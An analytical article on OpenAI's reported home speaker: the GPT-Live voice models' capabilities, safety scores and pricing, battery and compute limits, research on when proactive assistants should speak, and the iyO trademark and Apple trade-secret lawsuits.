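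Safety results mostly improved as well. OpenAI tested the models on difficult prompts from real users who had agreed to share their audio, and measured how often the replies were acceptable. The score for prompts about illicit behaviour rose from 0.74 with Advanced Voice Mode to 0.97 with GPT-Live-1, and the score for self-harm rose from 0.89 to 0.96. The comparison somewhat favours the new models because OpenAI built the test around cases that Advanced Voice Mode had handled badly, and almost any other model would do better on those.

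However, GPT-Live-1 scored lower than Advanced Voice Mode on emotional reliance, where a user comes to depend on the AI for support or company (0.82 versus 0.88). OpenAI says the drop is not statistically significant, and the score rose from 0.72 to 0.91 on artificially generated prompts, so the evidence for a real decline is weak. But OpenAI reportedly wants its speaker to seem alive, and a more natural voice seems most likely to cause trouble in this category.

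The Information's sources had expected a new model in the first quarter of 2026, but OpenAI released GPT-Live just over three months after the quarter ended. OpenAI released GPT-Realtime-2 in May and called it its first voice model with "GPT‑5‑class reasoning", according to TechRadar's *OpenAI has 3 new AI voice models*. That model was for developers, though, and GPT-Live fits the January description of real-time conversation much better. In mid-June, TestingCatalog's *OpenAI prepares major ChatGPT voice upgrade with GPT-Bidi-1* reported signs of a model that could listen and speak at once on the web and in the mobile app. GPT-Bidi-1 seems to have been GPT-Live's working name. The delay probably mattered little for the device, which was not due to ship until 2027 at the earliest.

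It is harder to tell whether more people now want to talk to ChatGPT. OpenAI said at the launch that more than 150 million people a week spoke to it using features such as Voice and Dictation. That is a bit under one in five of the 800 million weekly users ChatGPT had in January, though ChatGPT had probably grown by July. Dictation also inflates the number, because someone who dictates a question and reads the answer is not having a spoken conversation. The figure predates any effect GPT-Live could have had, so it is a useful baseline but doesn't show whether the new system attracted more people.

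Axios' *OpenAI bets voice will become AI's primary interface with new models* (2026) reported that OpenAI sees GPT-Live as a step towards people using AI mainly by talking. At the press briefing, OpenAI said it had no hardware news to share, so the link between GPT-Live and the speaker is still based on Bloomberg's unnamed sources.

### From a phone to a kitchen counter

OpenAI released an updated voice model, GPT-Live-1.1, to ChatGPT's Plus and Pro subscribers on 15 October and to developers on 19 November, according to *OpenAI開放GPT-Live-1.1語音模型 AI能邊聊天邊處理任務* (2026) in Taiwan's Liberty Times (自由時報). The update recognises speech more accurately, especially letters and numbers, and keeps a steadier voice and accent when it changes language. Developers also get a cheaper standby mode, in which the model stops computing after 5 to 60 seconds of silence but keeps the connection open until someone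 speaks. This would suit a device that spends most of the day in a quiet room.

The known faults are also more serious for a speaker than for a phone. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Voice*, a help page that covers GPT-Live-1.1, says the system is mainly for one-on-one conversation and may respond when people are talking to one another. A phone user can avoid this by starting a voice chat only when alone. A speaker on a kitchen counter would hear family conversations every day but is supposed to join in only when someone wants it to. Its reported camera might help by showing whom a person is facing, though no report says OpenAI plans to use it this way.

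Background noise and long pauses can still make GPT-Live interrupt or stop speaking. Users can tell it to wait until they ask for a response, but OpenAI warns that pauses and other sounds may still trigger one. The company suggests using headphones or moving somewhere quieter, which is little help to someone using a speaker while cooking.

GPT-Live can't yet watch live video. OpenAI said in July that it was working to add video and screen sharing "soon", but in mid-November only Advanced Voice Mode offered them, and OpenAI planned to retire that mode on 11 December. GPT-Live does accept still pictures in ChatGPT. The developer version takes only text and speech, so an application has to send images to a separate model. OpenAI could connect the speaker's camera in the same way, which would be enough to identify the food on a counter. Following someone's hands as they cook would be harder,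 because the separate model would have to keep up with the conversation.

The most awkward gap is that GPT-Live does not support spoken approval. It can work with apps such as email, but when an action needs the user's approval, the user has to tap a control on the screen. Caution is reasonable because a television or a visitor could say "yes" at the wrong moment, and GPT-Live already has some trouble telling who is talking to whom. A speaker without a screen would need another method. It could send the request to its owner's phone, which is safe but loses much of the convenience of a voice device, or it could use the face recognition reported for purchases before accepting a spoken yes.

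## What makes an always-available assistant hard to build?

In October 2025, nine months before GPT-Live came out, the Financial Times reported, citing unnamed sources, that OpenAI and Ive still had to solve problems that could delay the device. Android Authority's *OpenAI's always-on AI device is plagued by various issues* (2025) lists the main ones as the assistant's personality and voice, privacy, and the cost of computing power for a mass-market product. One of the newspaper's sources called such problems typical of product development. OpenAI did not immediately respond to a request for comment, according to *Legendary Apple designer Jony Ive wants to fix our relationship* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025). That same week, Ive said on stage that the team had 15 to 20 "really compelling" product ideas and was struggling to focus, so the sources may not all have had the same design in mind.

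One source said the team wanted the assistant's personality to be like "a friend who's a computer who isn't your weird AI girlfriend". The assistant had to be neither too flattering nor too blunt, and to recognize when a conversation was over. Later reports suggest that OpenAI became more ambitious. By July 2026 it wanted the speaker to seem "human-like", as Fortune put it, and to feel like the physical manifestation of ChatGPT, according to Moon (2026), in *OpenAI's first device will reportedly be a 'humanlike' rechargeable speaker*. GPT-Live gives OpenAI a convenient way to adjust the assistant's manners. Developers write separate policies for interruptions and for murmurs such as "mm-hmm", according to OpenAI's prompting guide, so new instructions may be enough to fix a talkative assistant without a new model. OpenAI would still have to choose a default that suits very different households.

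There is less sign of progress on privacy. The Decoder's *OpenAI's new AI device reportedly faces technical hurdles* described the issue as unresolved, especially for always-listening devices. Later reports have said more about what data the speaker would collect than about how OpenAI would protect it. They don't specify which recordings would leave the device or how long OpenAI would keep them.

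A source told the Financial Times that Amazon and Google had enough computing power for their assistants, while OpenAI was "struggling to get enough compute for ChatGPT, let alone an AI device". The shortage has probably eased for voice, because in 2026 OpenAI made GPT-Live available to free users and then sold it to developers. But a device that people use all day would need much more computing power.

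### What runs on the device and what runs in a data centre

For most of the day, an ordinary smart speaker only listens for one phrase, such as "Alexa". A low-power chip holds the last second or two of sound in memory and compares it with that phrase. When the chip finds a likely match, it wakes a faster processor, which runs a small model to check that a person in the room said the phrase. If it confirms this, the speaker sends the request to a data centre, where a large model works out the answer. Each stage is more capable than the one before but costs more to run, so keeping the later stages idle until they are needed saves money and power.

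Engineers use a similar split inside wearable devices. *OpenGlass* (2026), a design for AI glasses, uses one chip to coordinate the system and another for machine learning. The largest models still have to run off the device. Android Authority noted that even OpenAI's small downloadable model needed a powerful phone chip and a lot of memory. Using a data centre makes the hardware cheaper and the answers better, but the assistant depends on an internet connection.

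One of the Financial Times' sources said OpenAI's device would always be on, with no wake phrase, and that its sensors would gather information through the day to build the assistant's "memory". If that is still the plan, the usual arrangement no longer works, because the first chip has no fixed pattern to look for. A chip that can recognise "Alexa" without understanding anything else can't detect that someone is leaving for a birthday party without the present they talked about on Tuesday.

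To notice that its user has forgotten a gift, an assistant needs a model that interprets ordinary speech or pictures all day and compares them with information it already has. OpenAI could put a larger model in the device, which would add cost and heat, or stream everything to a data centre, which would use far more computing power and make privacy harder to protect. As a compromise, a small model on the device could write short notes about what the device senses and send only those, but this would lose any detail the model classified as unimportant.

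Some unprompted help, such as a bedtime suggestion based only on email, avoids the problem because a data centre can do all the noticing.

### What an hour of conversation a day would cost

OpenAI's published prices for developers give a rough idea of the cost of serving a device like this. Suppose its owner has six ten-minute conversations a day with the assistant, 30 days a month. The owner and the assistant each speak for half the time, in 15-second turns.

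OpenAI's *Flagship models*, a price list from November 2026, charges $0.05 a minute for GPT-Live-1.1. At an hour a day, or 1,800 minutes a month, the voice model would cost $90 a month. The text model that handles harder questions costs extra. In a billing example, OpenAI pairs 7.5 cents of voice time with 2 cents of other work. At that ratio, the text model would add $24 a month.

GPT-Realtime-2.1, the turn-based alternative, charges by the token. A second of the user's speech counts as 10 tokens and a second of the assistant's as 20, so each day's conversation produces 18,000 input tokens and 36,000 output tokens, which cost about $2.88 at $32 and $64 per million. The model also reprocesses the earlier conversation at every turn. If OpenAI's discount for repeated material applies throughout, this adds about 21 cents a day, bringing the total to roughly $93 a month.

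| Service | US dollars a month |
|---|---|
| GPT-Live-1.1, voice only | 90 |
| GPT-Live-1.1 with a text model | about 114 |
| GPT-Realtime-2.1 | about 93 |
| GPT-Realtime-2.1 mini | about 32 |
| ChatGPT Go subscription | 8 |
| ChatGPT Plus subscription | 20 |
| ChatGPT Pro subscription | 100 to 500 |

At these prices, a $20 Plus subscription would pay for about 13 minutes of GPT-Live a day. If OpenAI sold the speaker for $300 with no subscription, that would cover an hour of use a day for a little over three months, before any hardware costs.

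These are OpenAI's selling prices, which presumably include a profit margin, and most owners would talk for much less than an hour a day. Still, the gap is wide enough that I expect a subscription, a usage limit or a cheaper voice model for long conversations.

Keeping the connection open between conversations would cost much more than the conversations themselves. GPT-Live charges a standby rate of $0.02 a minute while it waits for someone to speak. With an hour of conversation a day, the other 23 hours would cost $27.60, or $828 a month. OpenAI advises developers to close idle sessions, and a speaker with a simple trigger on the device could do the same.

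Capacity matters as well as price. If a million owners each talked for an hour a day, OpenAI would have to run about 42,000 conversations at once on average. If half of that talk fell within four evening hours, the average during those hours would be 125,000. OpenAI's *GPT-Live 1* limits each developer on the highest published tier to 500 simultaneous sessions, but that doesn't show how many OpenAI could handle in total.

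### Streaming all day on a small battery

*EventHOI* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) measured the power use of a small circuit board with a camera, the kind hobbyists use to build smart glasses. The board drew 0.1 watts when idle, 0.7 watts when taking one picture a second, and 1.1 watts when also sending the pictures over Wi-Fi. The paper estimated battery life for a 200 mAh cell, which stores roughly 0.75 watt-hours.

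Suppose a second device has the same battery but wakes only on demand, streaming for two minutes in every hour and idling for the other 58. Its average draw is (2 × 1.1 + 58 × 0.1) ÷ 60, or about 0.13 watts.

| Behaviour | Average power | Battery life |
|---|---|---|
| Streams pictures continuously | 1.1 W | about 40 minutes |
| Wakes for two minutes an hour | 0.13 W | about 5.6 hours |
| Wakes for two minutes an hour, with idle power cut to 0.02 W | 0.06 W | about 13 hours |

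Waking on demand makes the battery last about eight times as long. Most of the remaining energy is used while waiting for a trigger, so a more efficient trigger chip helps more than a more efficient camera. The 0.02-watt figure is assumed, not measured.

Streaming sound takes less power than streaming pictures, but it still drains a small battery quickly. *Lessons Learned from Developing a Privacy-Preserving Multimodal Wearable for Local Voice-and-Vision Inference* (2025) describes an ear-worn prototype, also with a 200 mAh battery, that would last roughly two hours when listening continuously.

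Commercial products are better engineered but face similar limits. The first Ray-Ban Meta glasses lasted about 30 minutes when recording video continuously, according to *SpeechLess* (2026). *Full System Architecture Modeling for Wearable Egocentric Contextual AI* (2025) calculates that glasses with a 3 watt-hour battery could average only about 0.2 watts to last 15 hours. The camera alone in Zhang and colleagues' test used three times that. Heat is also a constraint, as it was for the Humane AI Pin, a wearable assistant from 2024.

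One wearable system uses a low-power sensor to decide when its main camera should run. The sensor, an event camera, registers only changes in brightness and uses less than 0.01 watts. When its signal suggests that the wearer's hands are handling something, the system turns on the colour camera. This cut the power needed for constant monitoring to less than a fifth of what continuous recording used, with little loss of accuracy in recognising what the hands were doing. It works because the designers knew what to look for, whereas a general assistant would have to watch for many kinds of event.

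Power is less of a constraint for the reported speaker than for glasses or earbuds. With a phone-sized battery of about 10 watt-hours, the same board could stream pictures for nine hours, though loud music and moving parts would shorten that considerably. It could also stay plugged in. This may be one reason to release a speaker before a wearable, though none of the reports gives it as OpenAI's reason.

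### When should the assistant speak?

A proactive assistant can fail by interrupting when nobody wants it to, or by staying silent when it could have helped. Making it more cautious reduces unwanted interruptions but also makes it miss more chances to help. If a useful remark does the owner *b* units of good and an unwelcome one does *c* units of harm, the assistant should speak only when the chance that the remark is useful exceeds *c* ÷ (*b* + *c*). If the harm is three times the good, that chance must exceed 75%.

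An always-available assistant is hard to build because the moments when it would be useful to speak are rare. *Ambient @ EgoProactive 2026* (2026) describes a competition in which a model watches someone carry out a task and decides about every eight seconds whether to interrupt. At that pace, a home speaker would make 4,500 decisions in ten hours. Suppose ten of those moments deserve a remark. A model that catches nine of them but speaks wrongly at 1% of the others would interrupt needlessly about 45 times. A stricter setting might cut the error rate to 0.1% and the needless interruptions to four or five, but catch only five of the useful moments. These percentages are invented, but they show why an assistant that is right 99% of the time could still interrupt too often for people to tolerate.

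*Jarvis* (Oh, Hiraki and colleagues, 2026) tested this trade-off with a voice agent that joins Zoom meetings. The agent reads a document beforehand and speaks when the group gets a fact wrong or can't answer a question that the document covers. It normally waits until the problem lasts for a second turn of the conversation, and it separately checks for signs that the participants have already fixed it.

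The researchers first ran the agent on simulated discussions of 180 research papers, with 4,320 planted events. It responded to 91% of the unanswered questions and 77% of the uncorrected errors, and stayed silent in 97% of the cases where the speakers sorted things out themselves. Without the delay and the check, it stayed silent in only 16% of the cases where a speaker corrected their own mistake.

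They then held 14 live sessions with 23 participants. The conversations contained 223 errors and questions that the agent could have acted on. It acted on 155, participants resolved 19 first, and 49 went unresolved. Only one of its 164 planned interventions was factually wrong, and it never delivered that one. Its mistakes were therefore mostly failures to intervene, yet five participants thought it intervened too much. Four thought it intervened too little and 14 were satisfied, so no single setting would have pleased everyone.

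Participants also tried a version that raised a virtual hand and waited for permission. Ten preferred it, five preferred the agent to speak directly, and eight said it depended. Asking permission makes interruptions less intrusive, but the agent misses more chances to speak. Nine interventions expired because nobody called on it within a minute. OpenAI's speaker could similarly use its reported lights to show that it has something to say, although no report describes such a feature.

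An assistant is harder to build for a kitchen than for a meeting about a document, because the agent could be checked against the document, but nothing comparable settles whether someone should go to bed. Participants also said they would not want the agent in some settings, including private conversations with family and friends, which a home speaker would hear. Most participants were students or worked in technical fields, so other households might be even less tolerant.

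Unprompted help may be more welcome when it is specific. In a study with 20 participants, *ProAgent* (2025) found that people preferred concrete information, such as an arrival time, to a general offer of help, which often felt like a needless interruption. It also found that seeing a relevant object was not a good enough reason to speak. For example, a speaker that suggested a recipe whenever it saw an egg would soon annoy people.

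Owners could also choose the triggers. *From Reactive to Proactive* (2026) includes tests of voice agents that wait for a topic or sound the user has specified. A parent, for example, might ask a speaker to say something if the baby cries. The assistant then has permission in advance and much less to listen for, but this falls short of the proactive help OpenAI reportedly wants.

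## Why will the device not be called io?

OpenAI has had to give up the name io, which its hardware venture had used since 2023. An April 2026 injunction bars OpenAI from using it, to protect iyO, a small company whose registered trademark sounds the same.

iyO makes an "audio computer" that people wear in their ears and control by talking. The product, the iyO One, costs $999. Buyers have to book an ear-cleaning appointment and go through a custom fitting, according to evidence that OpenAI gave the US District Court for the Northern District of California.

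### How the two companies knew each other

iyO claims that Altman, Ive and OpenAI had known about the company and its technology since at least 2022, and that talks about a possible investment continued into the spring of 2025, as Fortune (2025) reported when the case began. Court documents also show that Jason Rugolo, iyO's chief executive, had tried to hire Evans Hankey while she was still at Apple, according to 9to5Mac's *Sam Altman and Jony Ive lose appeal over ‘io’ name*.

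Rugolo asked Altman for funding in early 2025. Fortune (2025) quotes Altman's reply that March: "thanks but im working on something competitive so will (respectfully) pass!" Altman added in parentheses that the project was called io, so Rugolo knew the name about two months before the public did.

OpenAI portrays iyO as a company disappointed that OpenAI did not invest in it or buy it. Altman wrote on social media that Rugolo had been "quite persistent" in seeking such a deal, and he called the lawsuit "silly, disappointing and wrong". OpenAI told the court that some of what iyO sent was unsolicited, and executives said that iyO's product had not worked properly in a demonstration. This account may well be accurate, but it also confirms that OpenAI and io knew about iyO before they announced the io name.

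Altman and Ive acquired the domain io.com in August 2023. Altman said in his written declaration that "io" referred to a computer's input and output. This is plausible, since engineers have used the abbreviation for decades and Google calls its annual developer conference I/O. But a trademark case depends mainly on what buyers are likely to think, so an innocent origin does not settle it.

### Why a court could act before anything was on sale

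iyO sued on 9 June 2025, less than three weeks after OpenAI announced the io purchase. It asked the same day for a temporary restraining order, an emergency order that holds matters in place until a court can consider them more fully. OpenAI replied that iyO's claims of confusion were "purely hypothetical", according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fires Back at IYO’s Bid to Block Use of Io Products Name* (2025). Judge Thompson granted the order on 20 June, and within two days OpenAI had taken down its announcement and the video.

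OpenAI appealed, arguing that io had not released or advertised a product and would not do so for at least a year. At the hearing in November, Judge Daniel Bress was unconvinced. "I mean, we've seen the video," he said, as quoted in Bloomberg Law's *Ninth Circuit Skeptical About OpenAI’s Bid to Undo ‘io’ Ban* (2025).

The panel upheld the restraining order on 3 December. Its ruling, *IYO, Inc. v. IO Products, Inc* (U.S. Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit, 2025), gives two reasons why iyO did not have to wait for a sale. First, trademark law covers advertising as well as sales, and the May video was arguably an infringing advertisement because OpenAI had designed it to build anticipation for io's first product. Second, even if the video did not infringe, a court can act when infringement is imminent. Judge Thompson had found that io already had a working prototype that would compete with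 iyO's product and reach the market under the disputed name.

OpenAI's argument that a sale was at least a year away therefore helped little, because the federal appeals judges considered a year close enough. They also took the video to confirm a release "sometime in 2026", so they too confused unveiling the device with shipping it.

Acting early is practical because changing a name is expensive once a company has printed the boxes and paid for a launch campaign. By then, the smaller company may also have lost its identity.

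### How the court compared the two names

A similar name can infringe a trademark if it is likely to confuse buyers about who makes a product. Usually, the newcomer benefits from a famous company's reputation. iyO alleges the opposite, which lawyers call reverse confusion, where the newcomer is so much better known that people think the older, smaller company is part of it. Someone who hears a friend praise an "eye-oh" might look it up, find OpenAI and never learn that iyO exists. Or they might find iyO and assume it is selling OpenAI's device or a cheap imitation.

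Federal courts in California weigh eight factors, which don't all have to favor the same side. The table gives Judge Thompson's findings from April 2026.

| Factor | Main facts | Favours |
|---|---|---|
| Strength of the names | iyO's name is distinctive; io's launch received national coverage | iyO |
| Related products | Both companies promised a more natural way to use AI than a traditional computer | iyO |
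| Care taken by buyers | The iyO One is expensive and needs a fitting | Neither |
| Similarity of the names | One letter apart and pronounced identically | iyO |
| Sales channels | Both would sell online | iyO, slightly |
| Actual confusion | Reactions from investors, and a survey | iyO, slightly |
| Intent | OpenAI and io knew of iyO when they announced the name | iyO |
| Expansion into each other's market | Neither side relied on it | Neither |

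The similarity of the names and the relatedness of the products matter most, and the names were easy to find similar. OpenAI's best chance was to argue that the products were unrelated, because Tang Tan had told the court that the prototype was neither in-ear nor wearable. But the judges compared the products' purpose as well as their shape, and both companies had presented theirs as a replacement for the traditional computer. Altman's email probably also hurt OpenAI, since the appeals court noted that correspondence from io had called its product "competitive" with iyO's. OpenAI was also still keeping the device's functions secret, so it had little evidence that the products were different.

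OpenAI did better on one factor, how much care buyers take. Someone who has their ears cleaned and spends $999 on a device probably knows which company is selling it. OpenAI argued that iyO was selling to audiophiles and AI enthusiasts, and iyO admitted that it was not yet trying to make a mass-market device. Judge Thompson thought this evidence might help OpenAI but treated the factor as neutral.

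The survey is weaker than its headline number suggests. Mark Keegan, an expert hired by iyO, found that 62.3% of respondents were confused, but that figure fell to 24% after he subtracted the control group's result. About 38% of the control group must therefore have given answers that counted as confused. The 24% is still above the 15% that iyO described as the usual threshold.

OpenAI objected that more than 35% of the respondents had household incomes below $50,000 and were unlikely to buy a $1,000 device. It also objected that the survey left out OpenAI's name and logo, which shoppers would presumably see on a real product. The first objection is good, but the second is less convincing in a case about reverse confusion, because a buyer who knows that io belongs to OpenAI might be more inclined to think that iyO does too. Judge Thompson did not decide whether the survey was accurate, saying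 she did not need to at this stage. OpenAI had not offered a survey of its own.

### Why OpenAI's promise was not enough

In February 2026, OpenAI told the court that it had dropped "io" after reviewing its product names. It saw little left to argue about and offered to leave the restraining order in place if the next hearing could wait until January 2027. iyO refused because the order was temporary and the proposal gave it no lasting assurance. It said the uncertainty was using up its money and discouraging investors. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails to Delay Trademark Suit After Abandoning ‘Io’ Name* (2026) reported that Judge Thompson rejected the postponement on 10 March, finding that OpenAI had waited more than six months after acquiring io to ask for it.

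At the hearing on 14 April, the judge wondered why OpenAI, which had already given up the name io, wanted to delay a ruling on it until about a month before its hardware might appear. "It just was a red flag," she said, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI’s ‘io’ Move Is ‘Red Flag’ in Trademark Suit, Judge Says* (2026).

iyO was also suspicious of eight trademark applications for computer hardware, filed by a company called Weynorth Limited for names close to both iyO's and the one in OpenAI's May announcement. Technology companies often register names through obscure firms to keep them secret, so iyO asked OpenAI for any documents about Weynorth. OpenAI objected to the requests without saying whether it was connected to Weynorth. On the day of the hearing, OpenAI told the court that Weynorth had abandoned the applications four days earlier.

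Judge Thompson declined to consider that news because OpenAI had raised it too late under the court's rules. OpenAI could have said plainly that it had no connection with Weynorth, and the judge held its lack of a proper answer against it. The episode does not prove that Weynorth was acting for OpenAI.

She granted the preliminary injunction on 23 April. iyO had to show that it was likely to win, that without an order it would suffer harm that money could not easily repair, and that fairness and the public interest favoured an order. The law presumes such harm when the owner of a registered trademark is likely to win, although the other side can try to disprove it. On fairness, she reasoned that the order would barely affect OpenAI if it really had dropped the name, and that iyO needed the protection if OpenAI had not.

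This is a strong argument for the injunction, but it makes the ruling weaker evidence of OpenAI's intentions. OpenAI did not ask for a bond, which can compensate a defendant if an injunction later proves unjustified. By then the name was probably worth little to OpenAI.

### What the order allows

The injunction bars OpenAI from using "io", or anything confusingly similar to iyO's trademark, to market or sell AI-powered devices. It does not stop OpenAI from developing, showing or selling the device under another name.

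OpenAI can still mention io in some contexts. In July 2025 it reposted its announcement with an update about the merger, and iyO asked Judge Thompson to hold OpenAI in contempt. She agreed that the wording resembled the original but questioned whether the post marketed any actual product, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fights Sanctions at Hearing in ‘io’ Trademark Suit* (2025). She denied the motion that September. The appeals court later took this as confirmation that the restraining order covered only products sufficiently similar to iyO's audio computer. A portable speaker that people talk to would probably count as similar, given how broadly the judges compared the products.

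### The trade-secret claims

iyO widened the case on 13 March 2026, when it added Tan as a defendant and accused OpenAI and the others of misusing its trade secrets. To win such a claim, a company generally has to show that it had valuable information, took reasonable steps to keep it secret, and lost it to someone who acquired or used it improperly.

Most of the public detail comes from iyO. MacTech, relaying the company's account, says Tan ordered an iyO One in May 2024, 11 days after the release of a popular TED talk about it. Nine days later he contacted Dan Sargent, who led design and manufacturing at iyO, and arranged a dinner for early June. iyO says an examination of Sargent's laptop showed that he downloaded 33 secret files in the days before the dinner. It says he also exported 17 design files to formats that iyO did not use but other companies' software could read, and gave them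 meaningless names such as "grgrgege.x_t". According to iyO, Sargent has admitted bringing prototypes to show Tan.

If the account of the laptop is right, Sargent has a lot to explain, and iyO had already sued him separately in 2025. To make its case against Tan and OpenAI, iyO must also show that Tan received the downloaded file and that io used something from the prototype, since seeing it does not prove use. Tan's order proves very little because io bought headphones from many other companies.

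The reported design is another difficulty for iyO, because little of what it knows about fitting a computer into an ear would help with a speaker the size of a hockey puck. That knowledge could be more relevant if OpenAI also makes earbuds. Some of the technology may not have been secret if, as OpenAI says, iyO volunteered information to people it hoped would invest.

iyO nevertheless asked for a great deal. Its nine claims sought damages, profits and a share of the $6.5 billion io deal, to the extent that the price reflected iyO's ideas or name. iyO later announced that Omni Bridgeway, a company that finances lawsuits, was backing the case. Funders usually earn money only if the plaintiff does, so its involvement suggests that at least one outside firm thought iyO had a reasonable chance of being paid.

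The April injunction concerned only the trademark. OpenAI had asked the judge to strike or dismiss the amended complaint, but she had not ruled when the two sides began to settle.

### A settlement in principle

On 27 July 2026, the day before the hearing on that request, the parties told the court they had reached a settlement in principle and needed seven days to finish it. 9to5Mac's *iyO’s trademark lawsuit against OpenAI and Jony Ive paused over settlement talks* (2026) quotes the judge's response, which gave them until 6 August to ask for a dismissal or report on their progress, and moved the hearing to 8 September in case the talks failed. That day she would also hear OpenAI's separate request to change or end the injunction.

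No outlet appears to have reported a signed agreement, a dismissal or a collapse of the talks since then. The settlement probably went through, because several publications had followed the case closely and would probably have reported it if the case had resumed. The terms are not public. If the talks failed, a trial would still have to decide whether OpenAI infringed the trademark and whether anyone took or used iyO's secrets. The injunction established only that iyO was likely to prove infringement.

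A preliminary injunction lasts only as long as the lawsuit, so a settlement would replace it with whatever terms the two companies agreed on. iyO could in theory have sold OpenAI the right to use "io". That seems unlikely, because OpenAI's lawyers had told the court by the spring of 2026 that the company had adopted a different name. They do not seem to have disclosed the new name.

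## Could Apple's lawsuit delay or change the device?

Apple's lawsuit could force OpenAI to change how it makes the device, and that might delay the launch, but a court is unlikely to keep the device off the market. Apple has asked for an order that stops OpenAI from using Apple's trade secrets, but not for one that stops it from selling hardware.

Apple sued on 10 July 2026 in the same federal district as iyO, but before a different judge, Edward Davila in San Jose. The defendants are OpenAI's non-profit foundation, its commercial company, io Products, Tang Tan and Chang Liu, an electrical engineer who left Apple for OpenAI in January. Ive is not a defendant, as *Stolen laptops, data breaches, secret moles, and recruiting-as-espionage* (Forlini, 2026) noted, and neither is LoveFrom. An order could still affect Ive's work, because Apple wants it to cover everyone "in active concert or participation"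 with the defendants. For example, if the judge barred OpenAI from using a particular metal finish, LoveFrom could not avoid the order by specifying the finish itself.

### Files, interviews and a metal finish

Apple's *Complaint for Trade Secret Misappropriation and Breach of Contract* (2026) gives the most detail about Liu. Apple says he kept a work laptop when he left and, around 9 February, discovered that a login flaw still let him into Apple's network storage. He told Yu-Ting Peng, a colleague still at Apple, that this was "so funny". Over several weeks, while developing hardware for OpenAI, he allegedly downloaded dozens of confidential files, including a presentation on how Apple makes and tests circuit boards that covered which machines can diagnose which faults. Apple also says Liu told Peng, who joined OpenAI in April, which confidential material to study for her interview there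 and how to copy files without alerting the security team.

The recruiting claims centre on Tan. According to Apple, he used internal codenames to ask candidates about unreleased products, and told them to bring "actual parts", such as batteries and circuit boards, to interviews for "show and tell". One candidate had not known that employees could take parts out of the office. Apple also says that before recruits handed in their notice, OpenAI staff gave them an internal Apple document about the security checks on departing employees.

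The third group of claims concerns suppliers. Apple says OpenAI and io had one of Apple's partners carry out a secret, multi-step metal-finishing process for them, after misleading the partner into thinking Apple had agreed. Apple does not name the partner, describe the process or say what the metal was for.

OpenAI had its first prototypes by November 2025, before Liu arrived, so his files can't have shaped the basic idea. They could have helped with testing and production, roughly the stage the project had reached by 2026. The metal-finishing claim is the most likely to affect something a buyer would notice, because Bloomberg's sources describe a ring of high-quality metal.

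Much of Apple's evidence is messages that employees left on Apple laptops. These are better evidence than someone's memory of a conversation, but Apple chose which fragments to quote. JURIST's *Apple challenges OpenAI’s hardware push in trade-secret lawsuit* (2026) pointed out in July that no court had tested the claims.

Some of the conduct Apple describes is lawful. According to Reuters' *Apple sues OpenAI, two former employees for trade secrets theft* (2026), Stanford Law School professor Mark Lemley said that hiring hundreds of Apple employees is not illegal in California, where state law lets people leave for a competitor. But Lemley said that if those employees took confidential documents and OpenAI is using them, "that is a problem for OpenAI".

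This distinction has already helped OpenAI against Elon Musk's company xAI, which accused it of taking trade secrets through new recruits. Judge Rita Lin, who sits in the same district, dismissed that suit twice. She found that asking a new hire about past work is not the same as encouraging theft, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff*. OpenAI can raise the same objection to Apple's claims about interviews, although asking a candidate to bring a circuit board goes further than asking what they worked on. The objection is weaker against Apple's claims about downloads.

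Apple wants the return of its files, damages or a royalty, and extra damages for wilful conduct. It also wants preliminary and permanent injunctions against possessing, using or disclosing its secrets. The request for injunctions is "broad", as the law firm Lowenstein Sandler says, but it covers information rather than a named product.

### OpenAI's reply

OpenAI first responded that it had "no interest in other companies' trade secrets", Fortune (2026) reported. In a longer statement on 3 August, it called an injunction unnecessary "because we do not have, nor want, any of their trade secrets". In an October court filing, it said it was developing "a new family of devices designed for the AI era".

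The device's novelty is a weak defence on its own, because a speaker unlike anything Apple sells could still have a case finished by Apple's method, or circuit boards that OpenAI tested using Apple's notes.

OpenAI's evidence about Liu is more useful. Alongside its August statement, OpenAI published messages in which Apple employees kept asking him for technical help after he had left. On 5 March, for example, one asked him about a power component, and he told them which team folder to look in. Another person on the thread called the exchange "highly irregular" and asked to be taken off it. The messages make Liu look less like a spy and support OpenAI's complaint that Apple is careless about cutting off former employees' access.

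But the published messages don't explain everything. None was sent between 31 January and 14 February, when Apple says Liu got into its network storage. Answering a former colleague's questions also doesn't obviously require dozens of downloads. Each company has released the messages that suit it, so the full set could help either side.

OpenAI also corrected a smaller point in Apple's complaint, which said that Apple wrote to OpenAI in February and that OpenAI "never responded". OpenAI's general counsel, Che Chang, did write to Apple's in-house lawyers that evening, asking why someone claiming to represent Apple had emailed to thank him for a phone call that never happened. Apple's outside lawyer explained that he had meant that email for a former Apple employee named Wang. OpenAI treats the whole contact as a mistake, but the lawyer apologised only for this second email, so he apparently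 did mean to send Chang the first. Neither company seems to have pursued the matter before July.

OpenAI's August statement, its most detailed public defence, didn't address the metal-finishing claim, which matters most to the device's appearance. The omission proves little, since a company need not answer every allegation in public.

### What Apple has to show for an injunction

Like iyO, Apple has to show that it is likely to succeed, that it would suffer harm money could not repair, and that the balance of fairness and the public interest favour it. Federal courts in California sometimes accept serious questions about the merits instead of likely success if the balance of harm tips sharply towards the company making the request.

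Irreparable harm is harder for Apple to show, because trade-secret law has no presumption like the one that helped iyO. Apple argues that OpenAI builds more of the stolen information into its hardware every day, which makes the damage harder to undo, according to 9to5Mac's *Apple moves for preliminary injunction in OpenAI trade secrets lawsuit*. This is reasonable, because once an engineer has chosen a component based on someone else's test results, deleting the file doesn't reverse the choice. But Apple had concerns in February and didn't ask for an order until August, and courts often take a long wait as a sign that the harm isn't urgent. Apple can answer that it spent the time investigating.

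OpenAI's denial helps Apple on the balance of harm, because a company that neither has nor wants the secrets would lose little if a court barred it from using them. Judge Thompson reasoned similarly about the name io.

Federal law also limits what the judge can order. Under the Defend Trade Secrets Act, the 2016 law Apple relies on, a court cannot stop people from taking a job. It can put conditions on their work only if there is evidence that they threaten to misuse secrets, not merely because of what they know. Judge Davila therefore could not remove former Apple staff from OpenAI's hardware group just because they remember how Apple does things.

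### From the August motion to the October hearing

Before it filed its motion, Apple told OpenAI that it would not seek an injunction if OpenAI met five demands. By Apple's account, OpenAI agreed to stop accessing or using Apple's confidential information, to halt any continuing use or disclosure, and to preserve evidence. The companies could not agree on the other two demands, which were for forensic inspections of devices and accounts and for a search of OpenAI's systems for Apple's information.

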